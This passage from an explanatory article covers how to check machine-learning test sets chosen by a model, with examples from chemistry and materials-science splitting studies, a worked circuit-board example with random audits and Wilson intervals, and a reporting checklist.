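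A weakness of their measure is that it averages over all pairs, so close matches barely affect it. If a test molecule has a similarity of 0.1 to 999 training molecules and 0.9 to one near-copy, its average is 0.1008. In two of the three datasets where the measure showed no difference, the deep-learning model Chemprop still did significantly worse on the UMAP split than on the random one. Its AUROC for predicting whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain fell from 0.92 to 0.77. Similarity to the nearest training molecules would be a useful second measure.

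Knowing how the data was made can help more than measuring similarity. In *KinDEL*, Chen, Danel and colleagues (2025) released data on 81 million molecules, each assembled from three chemical building blocks. When they held out clusters of similar molecules, a random forest's mean squared error was 0.063, compared with 0.064 on a random split. When they instead held out pairs of building blocks, so that no training molecule combined the same two, the error was 0.154. Clustering by overall similarity had missed a difference that greatly affected the model's error.

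### Splitting by date

A date split trains a model on older data and tests it on newer data, which is how people will use it. Sheridan (2013) compared the estimates from several kinds of split with how well models later predicted new molecules. Random splits gave estimates that were too optimistic, holding out whole classes of molecules gave estimates that were too pessimistic, and date splits came closer to the true result. He recommended using date splits in addition to random splits.

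Harder tests are therefore not always more accurate. *SIMPD* (2023) points out that an overly pessimistic test can lead chemists to reject a useful model. It also notes that date splits are uncommon in published research because public data seldom record the order in which chemists made the molecules. Its algorithm imitates a date split, using the differences between early and late molecules in more than 130 projects at the drug company Novartis. For example, the later molecules had about three more non-hydrogen atoms.

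For the circuit boards, a date split keeps every photograph after the cut-off, so cracked boards appear in the test as often as customers send them. No selection by embedding offers this advantage. A date split can also pick up changes nobody thought to name, such as a new camera or supplier. But rare failures stay rare, and if little has changed since the cut-off, the split is nearly random.

### Testing at the edge of the data

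Zheng and colleagues built a split for the opposite purpose, to stress a model as much as possible without looking at any labels. They described each scaffold by a list of physical and chemical properties, again designed by people. They computed r, its distance from the typical scaffold, and d, its average distance to the ten nearest scaffolds, and then averaged the two ranks:

q = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d)

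The test set was made up of the scaffolds with the highest q, which are both remote and isolated. The control was an ordinary scaffold split with the same proportions and groups. Across six prediction tasks, error was higher on the new split than on the control by a median of 87%. The mean increase was 130%, but one task accounts for much of that.

The task was again to predict whether a molecule reaches the brain. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.879 on the scaffold split and 0.409 on the new split, which is worse than guessing. As molecules became more isolated, fewer of them reached the brain, but the network became more confident that they would. A graph network scored 0.659 on the new split, so both models lost accuracy, but only the weaker model's predictions were reversed. An evaluator who used only the scaffold split would have missed both the loss of accuracy and the reversal.

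No split was the hardest for every task. For predicting absorption in the gut, DataSAIL, a published alternative, was harder than the new split, with an AUROC of 0.412 compared with 0.538. The team with the circuit boards should therefore try more than one splitting rule. If the tested model does much worse on a manufacturer or period that the selected test barely covers, the test cases chosen using the selecting model have missed a weakness.

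### When a rule that looks hard is easy

Evidence from materials science, however, suggests that a rule people consider demanding may produce a test that is easy for a model. Embeddings can help explain why.

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) made over 700 tests by leaving groups of materials out of the training data, such as every material that contains a certain element or has a certain crystal symmetry. The models predicted how much energy is released or absorbed when a material forms. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. In the tests that left out one element at a time from a large database, a graph network had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of cases, and much simpler decision trees did in 68%.

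To see why, they used UMAP to reduce each material's representation to two numbers, then estimated how densely the training data covered the area around each test material. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% lay in areas that the training data covered well, although earlier researchers had treated them as a demanding test for models trained on simpler materials. When they left oxygen compounds out of the training data, 87% of those compounds lay outside the well-covered areas, and R² for them was close to 0.

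Mixing easy and hard tests could lead to a wrong decision about training, because anyone who judged by the easy ones would expect more data to help. More training data steadily improved the results on one of the easy tests, materials with five or more elements. But for hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error five times as large.

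These results are a good reason not to treat a person's rule as a gold standard, but they don't show that evaluators can rely on an embedding to choose which test items to keep. For the graph network, the representations came from the tested model itself and so share its blind spots. The density also predicted errors only on average, and some materials in covered areas had large errors. We know that most of the tests were easy because we can see that the models' predictions were close to the correct answers. An evaluator who dropped unlabelled photographs because they lay in covered areas would have no such evidence that the photographs were easy.

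### Labelling a random sample of the items left out

In the last and most direct check, the team draws a random sample from the 9,000 photographs that the selecting model left out, has people label the sample, and runs the tested model on it. If the team can run only one of the four checks, this one is the best choice, because it doesn't rely on a second model or on anyone guessing what is missing.

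Suppose the team labels 300 of these photographs and the tested model gets 9 of them wrong, or 3%. That implies about 0.03 × 9,000 = 270 errors among the photographs left out. The sample is small, so the team should also report a range. For a share p of n items, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 300, the interval runs from 1.6% to 5.6%, or roughly 140 to 500 missed errors.

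The selection did concentrate the errors, since the tested model's error rate is 20% on the selected photographs and about 3% on the rest. But the pool probably contains around 470 errors, and only 200 of them are in the test, so the test may miss more than half of the model's errors.

Looking at the nine photographs is as useful as counting them. If six show cracked boards and the selected test contains hardly any such errors, the team has found a blind spot. Each error in the sample represents 30 among the photographs left out, so these six suggest about 180 there. The team can then photograph more cracked boards and add a separate test for them.

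The first check makes this one more precise. If the team has already labelled the 770 extra photographs that the second model picked, it knows how many errors they contain and can draw its 300 from the 8,230 that neither model picked, where undetected errors from a shared blind spot are most likely to be.

Finding no errors in the sample would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that none exist. If the true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 photographs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the photographs left out could still contain around 90 errors. For a sample of n photographs, the error rate at which this chance falls to 5% is roughly 3/n. If a rare kind of failure occurs in 0.2% of the photographs left out, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none, and the team would need about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

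The sample can reveal only what the pool contains and what the labellers can see. If the pool has no photographs of a new type of board, or the crack is too fine to show in a photograph, the team will find nothing wrong. If a model does the labelling, the team also needs the corrections for judges. When a model has written the test, there are no leftover items to sample, so the team has to use a random sample of real requests instead.

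### What to report

A report on a test that a model selected should give readers enough information to repeat these checks, or at least to see which ones the team skipped:

- The selecting model and its version, the exact rule and thresholds, and any training data or base model that it is known to share with the tested models.
- Where the pool came from, how many items it held, how many the model selected, and how many of those people later removed.
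- A list of which items fell on each side, with the share of each label. Zheng and colleagues recommend this because even a split that ignores labels can shift them. In their brain task, 86% of the training molecules were positive, compared with 48% of the test molecules.
- How similar the test items are to the training data, both on average and for the nearest neighbours, under at least two representations.
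- Scores with error bars, and rankings, for the original test, for the one built with another model, and for a split by date or by a written rule.
- The simple features that best separate the selected items from the rest.
- The size of the random audit, the number and kinds of errors it found, and the interval for the items left out.

A team should state which inputs its headline figure covers. For the circuit boards, the team could write that the model erred on 20% of the 1,000 photographs the encoder selected, and on an estimated 3% (1.6% to 5.6%) of the 9,000 it left out. Reporting "20% error on unusual boards" would suggest the encoder had found all the unusual ones.
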